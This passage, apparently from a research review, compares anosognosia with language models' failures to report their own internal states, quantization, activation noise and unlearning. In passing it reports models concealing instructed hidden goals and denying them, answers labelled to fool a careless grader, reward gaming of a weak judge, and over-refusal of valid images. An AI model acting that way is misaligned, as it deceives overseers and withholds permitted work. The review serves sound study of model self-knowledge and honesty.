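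The researchers then replaced the activations for the answer's words with averages, and Gemma's high ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, Gemma's rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The line break therefore seems to hold both the answer's content and an assessment of the answer. This assessment also explained differences between ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not.

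In this case the model has an internal assessment, and its report reflects it. Gemma's ratings were still only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71). A self-report can therefore be poor because the internal assessment is weak, even when the model reports that assessment accurately.

Asking a model for a report can also change the state being reported. *Don't Ask* compared models' ratings of four states, such as interest and focus, with probe scores for the same states. Asking for a rating shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Where ratings and probe scores rose and fell together, the scores explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when measured before the question and 13.6% when measured after it. A mismatch between a probe and a later report may therefore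 mean the question altered the state.

Steering along a probe's direction changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models use some of this information. But the rating of a state usually followed another state's probe at least as closely as it followed the probe for that state.

### Concepts injected into activations

Researchers who ask a model about its internal state usually can't check the answer against a certain record of that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by creating the state himself. For example, he obtained a pattern for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on ordinary text. He told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and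 asked whether it noticed anything.

When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the models noticed and correctly named it about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a false alarm rate of about 0% in trials without an injection. In one trial, Claude reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have worked this out by reading its own words. It also called the thought "overly intense", which Lindsey suspects is embellishment.

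Claude failed to report the injected state in about four out of five of these trials, although the state was present in all of them. This is a dissociation between internal state and report, but the state is artificial. Claude's training never required it to notice such interference, whereas patients with anosognosia have lost an awareness that healthy people have.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey repeated the trial with the concept of bread injected into the activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. As with the patients who saw a motionless rubber hand move, an earlier intention seems to have shaped the report, though here the intention was injected.

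Later studies reproduced the detection but disagree about what the models detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* again reported no false alarms, and detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant they had been trained to be. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether models can detect an earlier injection during which they generated no text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen and Llama models and concluded that models can tell that something is unusual without being able to identify the concept.

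Small models may not detect injected concepts at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including "Can humans breathe underwater?" This general shift accounted for all of the model's apparent detection. Larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem, according to the paper.

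Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four open models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying whether it came from the text or from interference with their activations. Patients' slow responses to sentences about disability are similarly ambiguous.

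### Reports that describe a different computation

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

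Claude gave a standard explanation of addition, which is a clear case of recitation. The explanation is not evidence of a blocked signal, because a model can carry out a method without representing which method it is using, just as healthy people can retrieve a word without being able to report how their brains do it.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the difference between a report that depends on the computation it describes and one that doesn't. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character's hidden preferences were random weights on five features, such as noise and price. The model saw only which option each character chose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature.

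Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models by training small add-ons for new characters on top of the early and late versions. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choices and to reports, and compared the two profiles. A similarity of 1 would mean both tasks used the same parts in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

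A causal test supported this. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and then tested the model on the other. Accurate models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers that prepare a report cannot access information stored late in the network. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, its reports became much more accurate. This resembles the broken link in Schacter's account of anosognosia, except that the model lacked the link until training formed it.

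The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap, so the method can't yet be used to tell whether an individual model is accurate. All the accurate models were also derived from one version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones from another, so other differences between those versions may have contributed to the result.

### Whether an internal signal is knowledge

Comșa and Shanahan adopt a "lightweight account" of introspection, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. The philosopher Daria Zakharova rejects this account on three grounds in *Missing the Subject*.

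Zakharova argues that introspection needs a subject that persists through the process, and that a language model has none. Different computers may process successive steps of a conversation, and the character that seems to be speaking is like a fictional character whose diary sounds introspective. The diary at least has a real author, but Zakharova doubts that there is a thinking being behind a language model's text. Zakharova also argues that a person who introspects can't be mistaken about whose mental state it is, while a model relies on public text that could equally support a judgement about another system. Finally, Zakharova objects that many systems regulate themselves without introspecting, so an account based on self-monitoring would count far too many systems as introspective.

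The argument about public text works well against a model that infers its temperature setting from a sentence it has just written. It works less well against concept injection, where the text contains no trace of the injected concept. Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests privileged access, but they also require the system to represent the internal state as its own. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but the system would still lack that representation.

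Kumaran and colleagues' results are the best reply to these doubts. Gemma's assessment forms before the rating, contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and changes the rating when researchers transfer it to another case. Because it evaluates an answer Gemma has given, it does more than apply a threshold to a single number. On a functional view of knowledge, a state that carries information about success and guides what the system says about it can count as knowledge without a persistent self.

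A weakness of that reply is that the experiment included Gemma's earlier answer in the prompt, and Gemma would presumably have assessed someone else's answer there in the same way. The assessment may cover only whether an answer fits a question, with nothing to mark the answer as Gemma's own.

The comparison with anosognosia doesn't depend on settling what introspection is. Moro's patients who gripped a tray near the middle showed implicit knowledge of their paralysis, because the information guided their grip even though they denied being paralysed. By that standard, the early version of Atkinson's model knew the characters' preferences, since it used them to choose but couldn't describe them. The correctness probes don't meet the standard, because they show only that a researcher can extract information about failure. One steering experiment even suggests that statements and choices can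 share a signal. *Not One Belief* reports that steering Gemma models along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often they abstained.

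## Damaging a model and asking whether it notices

Lindsey injected concepts into Claude and could then compare its reports with a known internal state. Researchers who damage a model themselves can likewise compare its reports with a known fault. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (October 2026), Yoshihiro Izawa, Gouki Minegishi and Yoko Yamakata of the University of Tokyo lowered the precision of four models' weights and tested whether the models could detect the damage, first by introspection and then by reading their own text. The second test imitates the treatment in which patients watch a video of themselves.

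### Rounding a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers often store each one with 16 bits. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory and can lower quality. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest value that the smaller format can hold. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, did this in groups of 64 weights. The step between neighbouring values depends on the largest weight in the group and the number of bits, b:

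step = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

The computer stores each weight as a whole number of steps. If a group contains the weights 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055, at 8 bits.

| Original weight | Steps at 4 bits | Value at 4 bits | Steps at 8 bits | Value at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.331 |
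| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | −22 | −0.121 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.039 |

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits rounds more of the smallest ones to zero. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Khan and colleagues found that 15.8% of the weights became zero at 4 bits and 0.9% at 8 bits. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 49.4% at 16 bits, 48.7% at 8 bits and 35.1% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also favoured certain answer positions. When asked what would be most useful in a power failure, it chose option A in four different orderings of the options, whichever item was there. The original model chose the flashlights and batteries every time.

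Izawa and colleagues used this kind of rounding along with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that first calibrate on sample text.

### What the models reported

The four models were two from the Qwen family, one Llama and one Gemma, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each answered three questions at 16, 8 and 4 bits: whether anything inside it had changed, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions that varied in framing, instructions and order of options. For the first two questions, the prompt gave equal odds that the model was altered or unaltered, so there was no reason to assume it was intact. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

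The models' answers hardly differed between 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen model reported quantization more often, but Llama and the larger Qwen model changed little, and the error margins across quantization methods approached 20%. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shift to a general loss of performance rather than to awareness. The 16-bit versions were an essential baseline, because without them a model that always reports damage would appear to detect it.

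The researchers then placed a question and the model's own answer in the conversation before asking about its state, but this brought no consistent improvement. A video of a paralysed patient plainly shows the arm not moving, whereas the models' text may have contained no comparable evidence. To test this, the researchers had each version answer 3,000 questions, fed the answers to the 16-bit version, and trained a linear probe on its activations to identify which version had written each answer. The probe's accuracy stayed below 40%, compared with 33.3% by chance. At Gemma's best layer, it correctly classified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones. A model that learns nothing from such text therefore differs from a patient with severe anosognosia, who ignores obvious evidence.

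The activations of the quantized models were much more informative. The researchers gave all three versions the same prompts and trained a probe on the activations at the last token. Its accuracy was at chance before the first quantized layer and nearly 100% just after it. Accuracy dropped in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%. The overall size of the activations explained little of this, since a probe that used only size peaked at about 60%.

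The probe could have reached that near-perfect score by learning patterns that identify each version of the model but need not indicate that anything is wrong with it. Rounding shifts the activations for a given input in the same way every time. If the prompts all ended in the same marker, as chat prompts usually do, the early activations at that point would be nearly constant within each version, and the probe would only have to learn three patterns. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower, at roughly 70% to 90%, when the probe used the average over the whole prompt.

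### Training models to recognise quantization

Izawa and colleagues next fine-tuned the 16-bit versions to recognise text from the quantized ones. In one format, the model received a single text and had to name the bit-width of the version that produced it. In the others, it received two or three texts and had to pick the one produced at a given bit-width. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

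| Model | One text (chance 33.3%) | Two texts (chance 50%) | Three texts (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% → 35.3% | 49.2% → 58.3% | 34.2% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% → 37.8% | 48.7% → 58.9% | 38.1% → 61.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 32.8% → 38.2% | 50.2% → 64.0% | 34.6% → 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.8% → 39.0% | 50.2% → 60.1% | 36.4% → 62.7% |

To compare formats with different chance levels, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score each model had covered:

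corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, Gemma covered 7% of the distance with one text, 28% with two and 42% with three. The models succeeded mostly on 4-bit text, which they picked out of three texts more than 85% of the time. For 8-bit and 16-bit text, they were right less than half the time.

The undamaged model judged the text, so this experiment resembles asking a healthy observer about a patient. It could identify impaired text when shown normal text beside it, but hardly ever when shown the impaired text alone, and a model in ordinary use has only its own text to go by. The test may also have been harder than noticing damage in ordinary use, because the researchers had discarded refusals and repetitive or broken answers, which are probably the clearest signs of damage.

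In the fourth step, they trained the models to report their own bit-width. They used a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. For each model, they trained one LoRA and attached it to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. All three versions received identical prompts, so only their internal differences could indicate the right answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on 20 wordings they had left out of training. When they repeated the training with three copies of the same 16-bit model, labelled as if they differed, accuracy never exceeded chance, so the LoRA must have been using the internal differences in the original experiment.

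A blocked signal is unlikely to explain such quick learning, given the results on other kinds of quantization. When the researchers attached the add-on to 8-bit models made with AWQ or simple rounding, the models all answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept GPTQ but changed the number of weights per group from 128 to 64 or 256. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. When shown their own text, the trained models reported quantization or some other change more often at 8 and 4 bits, but also at 16 bits. The add-on had learned to match a few specific patterns to labels without learning what the patterns had in common.

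An earlier paper, *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025), reported that many models could accurately detect their own compression, especially when the prompt included examples. Izawa and colleagues object that those examples gave away the labels and that the study had no chance-level baseline. Their own add-on is another reason for caution, because it scored 100% without recognising quantization in general.

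### Whether there was a deficit to notice

Most of the 8-bit models had no impairment to notice. On two tests of general ability, 8-bit storage changed the average scores of three of the four models by 0.2 points or less. Gemma lost 6 to 8 points on average, almost entirely because AWQ works poorly on it. Even the 4-bit versions used to train the probes and the add-on lost little, with changes between +0.6 and −4.3 points. An 8-bit model that reports no modification is wrong about its weights but may be right about its abilities. Asking it for its bit-width is a little like asking a stroke patient which part of the brain was damaged, which a patient cannot feel with or without anosognosia.

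A few versions did have a severe deficit. Simple rounding to 4 bits lowered the larger Qwen model's score on one test from 69.1 to 25.8. That version is a much better candidate for anosognosia, but the main results average it with versions that were almost unimpaired. The questions also didn't cover what the models could still do. Having a model forecast its success on a set of tasks before and after quantization would match the clinical interview more closely. If its success fell and its forecasts didn't, the model would be failing to detect a real loss.

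Measurements of confidence come close to this experiment, and the results are mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit models were slightly less confident than the originals in most cases, but that higher confidence did not consistently go with higher accuracy. In the smaller of the two models that Khan and colleagues tested, confidence did not fall along with accuracy at 4 bits, and the calibration error was 0.33. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested a Llama model at roughly 5 bits and at 16 bits on the same 3,000 trivia questions. Across four subjects, the AUROC of its confidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits and from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits, with the subjects ranked in the same order. Mild quantization left this model's confidence about as informative as before. Khan's and Cacioli's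 measures both come from the probabilities a model gives its own answers, so what the model would say about its abilities could still differ.

The analogy is also weak because the models, unlike patients who remember a working arm, had nothing to compare themselves with. The researchers trained their probe on activations from all three versions, but each version has only its own activations and no record of what they were before quantization. A model may therefore be unable to detect a difference that is obvious to someone comparing all three.

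Izawa and colleagues propose an experiment in which a model would memorise the typical pattern of its unquantized state, then look for departures from it. This would give the model something like the comparator in theories of anosognosia. They also suggest letting models reason about their internal pattern before answering. Their experiments leave open whether larger models would do better, and whether models would notice other changes, such as the removal of whole layers.

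The authors accept that the causes differ. Patients with anosognosia have suffered damage to a working system for monitoring themselves, whereas language models probably never developed one. The authors still see a parallel with the selectivity of anosognosia, because the trained models could report a bit-width but not recognise an anomaly. That parallel is weak, since the models had been trained on the question about bit-width but not the one about anomalies.

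### Temporary damage to one network

Disturbing a model's activations for only part of a conversation gives the model an undisturbed part to compare it with. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them, either by setting a random share to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

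The researchers also asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals, to check whether the models were simply picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Over a range of strengths, the models located the disturbance and still answered more than 95% of the content questions correctly.

Most models also detected a disturbance when they saw only one sentence. With no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength that left their comprehension intact, most reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo rarely answered yes, which the researchers traced to a stage of training that made it more reluctant to say yes when uncertain but no less sensitive to the disturbance.

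Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached the opposite conclusion with eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered each model's activations at one layer in some trials, and in every trial asked the model whether anything had changed. The answers were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5007 in the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from two models. Probes separated altered from unaltered activations with 95.8% accuracy in one of these two models and 75.0% in the other, and made no errors on the test cases at later layers. After fine-tuning, one model reported all 100 alterations in a test set and raised no false alarms in 100 unaltered trials.

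Ferrara's probes are better evidence of an unreported signal than the probes on quantized models, because the altered and unaltered activations came from the same network. One model also seems to have detected more than it reported. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial it completed properly, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered its activations (AUROC 0.647). A high threshold for reporting an alteration would also produce this pattern. Alternatively, the alteration might lower the model's confidence in all its answers, which Ferrara could check by asking an unrelated question.

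The two studies may have reached different results because they damaged the models differently. Ferrara altered a single layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence in every layer, although disturbing only the first third of the layers worked at least as well. Fornasiere and colleagues also used mostly larger models. Neither result transfers easily to quantization, because both experiments left most of the computation intact, whereas rounding affects every word the model reads, including the question about its state. Noticing one disturbed sentence may also be more like noticing blurred print than recognising a fault in oneself.

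A model can also register interference and explain it wrongly. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment that altered models' answers while they were still writing them. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19 models, meaning they found the text less predictable, but almost none reported tampering. Many went off course or silently repaired the text, and those that mentioned something odd gave an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. These explanations resemble confabulation, though the models may have had little reason to suspect anyone else, since they normally write every word of their own answers.

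### Removing knowledge

Unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, creates a more definite deficit than quantization usually does. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning with questions about hazardous biology. The original model refused to answer or expressed uncertainty on 1.85% of them, compared with 1.36% after a method called RMU scrambled its internal representations of the subject. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn for its heart risks, an RMU model invented a description.

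This is closer to anosognosia than the quantization results are, because the model has lost an ability it once had and goes on answering as if nothing had changed. But the original model hardly ever admitted ignorance either, so the damage didn't remove a habit of admitting it. The researchers also asked the model about biology, not about what it still knew, so its answers are confabulations rather than explicit denials of the loss.

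Another kind of unlearning made models favour the last answer option, much as rounding had drawn Khan's model to option A. This preference could look like awareness of their own ignorance. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, these models often chose it, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". After the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose the added one about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

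A model can also deny knowledge it still has. If it was trained to say "I don't know" about a forbidden subject, it may still pick the right answers in a multiple-choice test. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the same two failures in models that process images, where unlearning can lead to confabulation or to a refusal that hides intact knowledge. To show that a model is aware of a loss, a study therefore has to show that the knowledge is gone and that the model admits the loss because it is gone.

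In some studies, researchers damage models but never ask them about the damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) covers 2,528 lesions in five small models, each made by deleting random weights from one component. The researchers scored all the results with a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The test measures how much the damage impaired the models' language, but not whether the models detected the loss.

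In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of the copy's weights with noise, after which it solved none of the test problems. They told the intact model that some values were corrupted, but not which ones. Using tools to read the weights and run the copy, the intact model found the fault and raised the copy's success rate to 33%. Three smaller models failed at the task. Fan and colleagues compare the model to a physician who falls ill and treats themself, but the model doing the repair was healthy and had been told about the damage, so the experiment did not test whether a damaged model can notice its own condition.

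## Training and feedback that change self-reports

The add-on trained to name its model's bit-width scored 100% but could not recognise other kinds of quantization. Training can therefore make a self-report accurate without giving the model general knowledge of its state. In the simplest case, a model could learn to end every answer with "I may have got this wrong", which would admit every mistake without helping anyone tell which answers were wrong.

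When training corrects a model's self-reports, three tests help to distinguish self-knowledge from a learned phrase. The correction should carry over to kinds of tasks that the training left out. It should lower the model's confidence only on tasks the model does badly. The model should also keep its abilities, because training can make "I can't do this" true by making the model worse.

A report can pass all three tests without depending on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) covers models trained to report their own neuron activations and attention weights. If a model can predict these values from the text, it can bypass the internal signal and still report them accurately. By the paper's standard, a faithful report must be accurate on new text and pass a causal test.

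### Learning which problems to hand over

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They first offered this choice to models without that training, from six families including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 maths problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition level. Every model chose to handle more problems itself than it solved in a separate attempt, and some delegated almost none.

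To create training labels, the researchers had each model attempt every training problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. A multiple-choice science question needed three successes, because lucky guesses are more likely. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance that a maths problem counts as solvable is

P(solvable) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

A problem that the model solves one time in five therefore has a 67% chance of counting as solvable. This standard is generous, since a model can be scored as right for keeping a problem that it will usually get wrong.

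The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a short analysis and a decision. A decision earned +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't. When all 16 decisions agreed, they earned the same score and the model couldn't learn from them, so training for the Qwen models started with problems that had produced both decisions. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still kept 484 of the 490 test problems.

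The main score, macro F1, gives equal weight to the decisions to solve and to delegate. For solving, precision is the share of a model's "solve" decisions that were right, and recall is the share of solvable problems that it kept rather than delegated. The same definitions apply to delegating.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 = (F1 for solving + F1 for delegating) / 2

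A model that can solve 60 of 100 problems scores badly if it is confident about every problem and keeps them all (0.375), or if it doubts itself on every problem and delegates them all (0.286).

Training can change what a model can do, so the researchers measured each model's abilities again afterwards and scored its decisions against the new measurements. The table gives the results for maths. The last column is for models the researchers instead fine-tuned to reproduce the labels alone.

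| Model | Macro F1 before training | Macro F1 after reinforcement learning | Ability kept after reinforcement learning | Ability kept after label-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 98.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 100.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 101.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 100.9% | 84.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 101.9% | 2.1% |
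| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 100.8% | 3.0% |

Label-only training destroyed most of the ability of four of the six models. On science questions, it left an average of 19.9% of their ability. The researchers tracked one Qwen model on these questions during training. Its decisions increasingly matched its original abilities while its actual abilities collapsed. The training had given it an outdated self-image, as some patients with anosognosia seem to have.

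Reinforcement learning preserved Qwen3-4B's ability and made it more selective about which problems to keep and which to delegate. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on explanations from a stronger model, it kept 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8% of the full set. Although those rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done better by keeping every problem. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right. In a practical test, a much larger model took over the problems Qwen3-4B delegated, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Delegating the same number at random raised it only to 72%.

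Much of this selectivity may come from recognising which problems look hard. The maths problems came from three sources that differed widely in difficulty. When Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, the scores fell by only 3.4 to 9.6 points. A model that could only tell school arithmetic from competition problems would therefore have achieved much of the result.

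The skill carried over to programming, which was not part of the training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B kept all 722 Python problems. After training on maths, it kept 83%, and its macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 with no loss of coding ability. It was still overconfident, since a single attempt succeeded only 58% of the time. Transfer from maths to science was weaker for Qwen3-4B, whose score rose from 0.42 before any training to 0.51.

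The researchers also compared the Qwen models with another model, OLMoE, on the programming problems. The Qwen models' decisions still correlated with their own success (0.22 to 0.32) after the researchers controlled for OLMoE's success on each problem. When the researchers instead controlled for the Qwen models' success, the decisions correlated only weakly with OLMoE's success (0.04 to 0.09). The decisions therefore reflect more than general difficulty. But a near-identical model, like those Song and colleagues used, would be a harder test than OLMoE, which comes from a different family. Another model trained on the same record of successes and failures might also have learned to make the same decisions.

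### Learning to decline an unsuitable image

A model can avoid describing a missing image by checking its input, without assessing its own abilities, but ordinary training gives it little reason to check. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that the usual training examples pair each question with the right image, so a model never learns what to do with the wrong one.

The paper's method has two stages. In the first, the model learns to pick which of five images belongs to a question, and training changes only the component that passes visual information to the language model. In the second, each question appears four times, with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer only when the image is the right one and to decline otherwise. The researchers used 3,000 questions, which gave 12,000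 examples.

This training cut mirage rates from 45–88% to 3–18%, but it also made the models refuse valid images more often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of these false abstentions, averaged over four runs, rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. The table breaks down that model's mirage rates. The d′ values were calculated for this report from those rates, with false abstentions as false alarms and all non-mirage replies to unsuitable images as hits.

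| Image supplied | Mirage rate before and after training | d′ before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% → 0.4% | 1.30 → 3.70 |
| Wrong image from another field | 23.7% → 3.5% | 2.66 → 2.86 |
| Wrong image from the same field | 37.5% → 24.4% | 2.26 → 1.74 |

The model became much better at telling blank images from valid ones. For wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray, the mirage rate seems to have fallen because the model declined more readily, not because it got better at detecting them. These d′ values are rough and probably overstate the untrained model's performance, because a reply that only describes the wrong image also counts as a hit.

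The threshold also differed between runs of the same training. False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs. In one run of InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy on them dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. The researchers could shift the threshold after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

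The correction transferred well between fields. When the researchers left a field out of training, the average mirage rate in the omitted fields was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On MMStar, a separate test, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

The training transferred poorly between kinds of unsuitable image. A model that practised declining only blank images produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images, far more than before training. Practice in refusing unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help either. The overall mirage rate after that training was 77.3%, compared with 44.7% for the untrained model. The training seems to have taught responses to particular kinds of input rather than a general habit of checking for evidence. A separate program that compared images with questions caught unsuitable images about as well, so the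 skill doesn't require self-knowledge.

### Rewarding an honest admission

Other researchers have trained models to admit faults after they occur. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 factual questions, each used in two conversations. In one, the assistant answered correctly and confirmed this when the user asked whether the answer was true. In the other, it answered wrongly and said so when asked. Without the correct answers, the model could have learned to admit an error whatever it had answered.

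The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal secret. When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The fine-tuned version almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. It still carried out the hidden goals as well as before.

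This correction is selective and transfers to very different tasks, but it shows only that training can get a model to report information it was withholding, since the hidden goal was written in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues also found that the model reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a broader method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to confess. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. That reward doesn't affect the one for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

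In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the counts right, and the labels could have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If so, the share of violations that it failed to confess was higher. For example, it would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases.

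A low miss rate doesn't rule out indiscriminate confession, since a model that confessed to everything would have a miss rate of zero. The judge is supposed to mark down inaccurate admissions, but it has no answer key to check them against. If most training answers broke some instruction and the judge was lenient, confessing every time would be an easy way to earn reward. OpenAI ran an experiment with a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse while the confessions improved, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its violations. This is encouraging, but the experiment again didn't measure how often the model confessed to violations it hadn't committed.

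OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confession training therefore seems to work mainly by removing a reason to withhold known violations. The remaining errors are closer to anosognosia, and rewarding honesty doesn't help a model report a mistake it hasn't detected.

### Admissions that come and go

Later training can also change how often a model admits its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that had already learned to admit when it failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding only correct solutions. The final versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the computer rounded its calculations during training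 could produce an equally wide spread.

Use of a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied similarly. With no rule for when to say it, trained versions of the model used it between 0% and 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined when to say it, nearly every version used it correctly. In these models, admitting failure looks more like a loosely specified habit than a stable result of noticing mistakes. Feng and colleagues did not find such a large spread in smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models.

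Penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers made admission more consistent. This cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.189 to 0.089, but the small model solved somewhat fewer puzzles.

### Adapters that describe a model's habits

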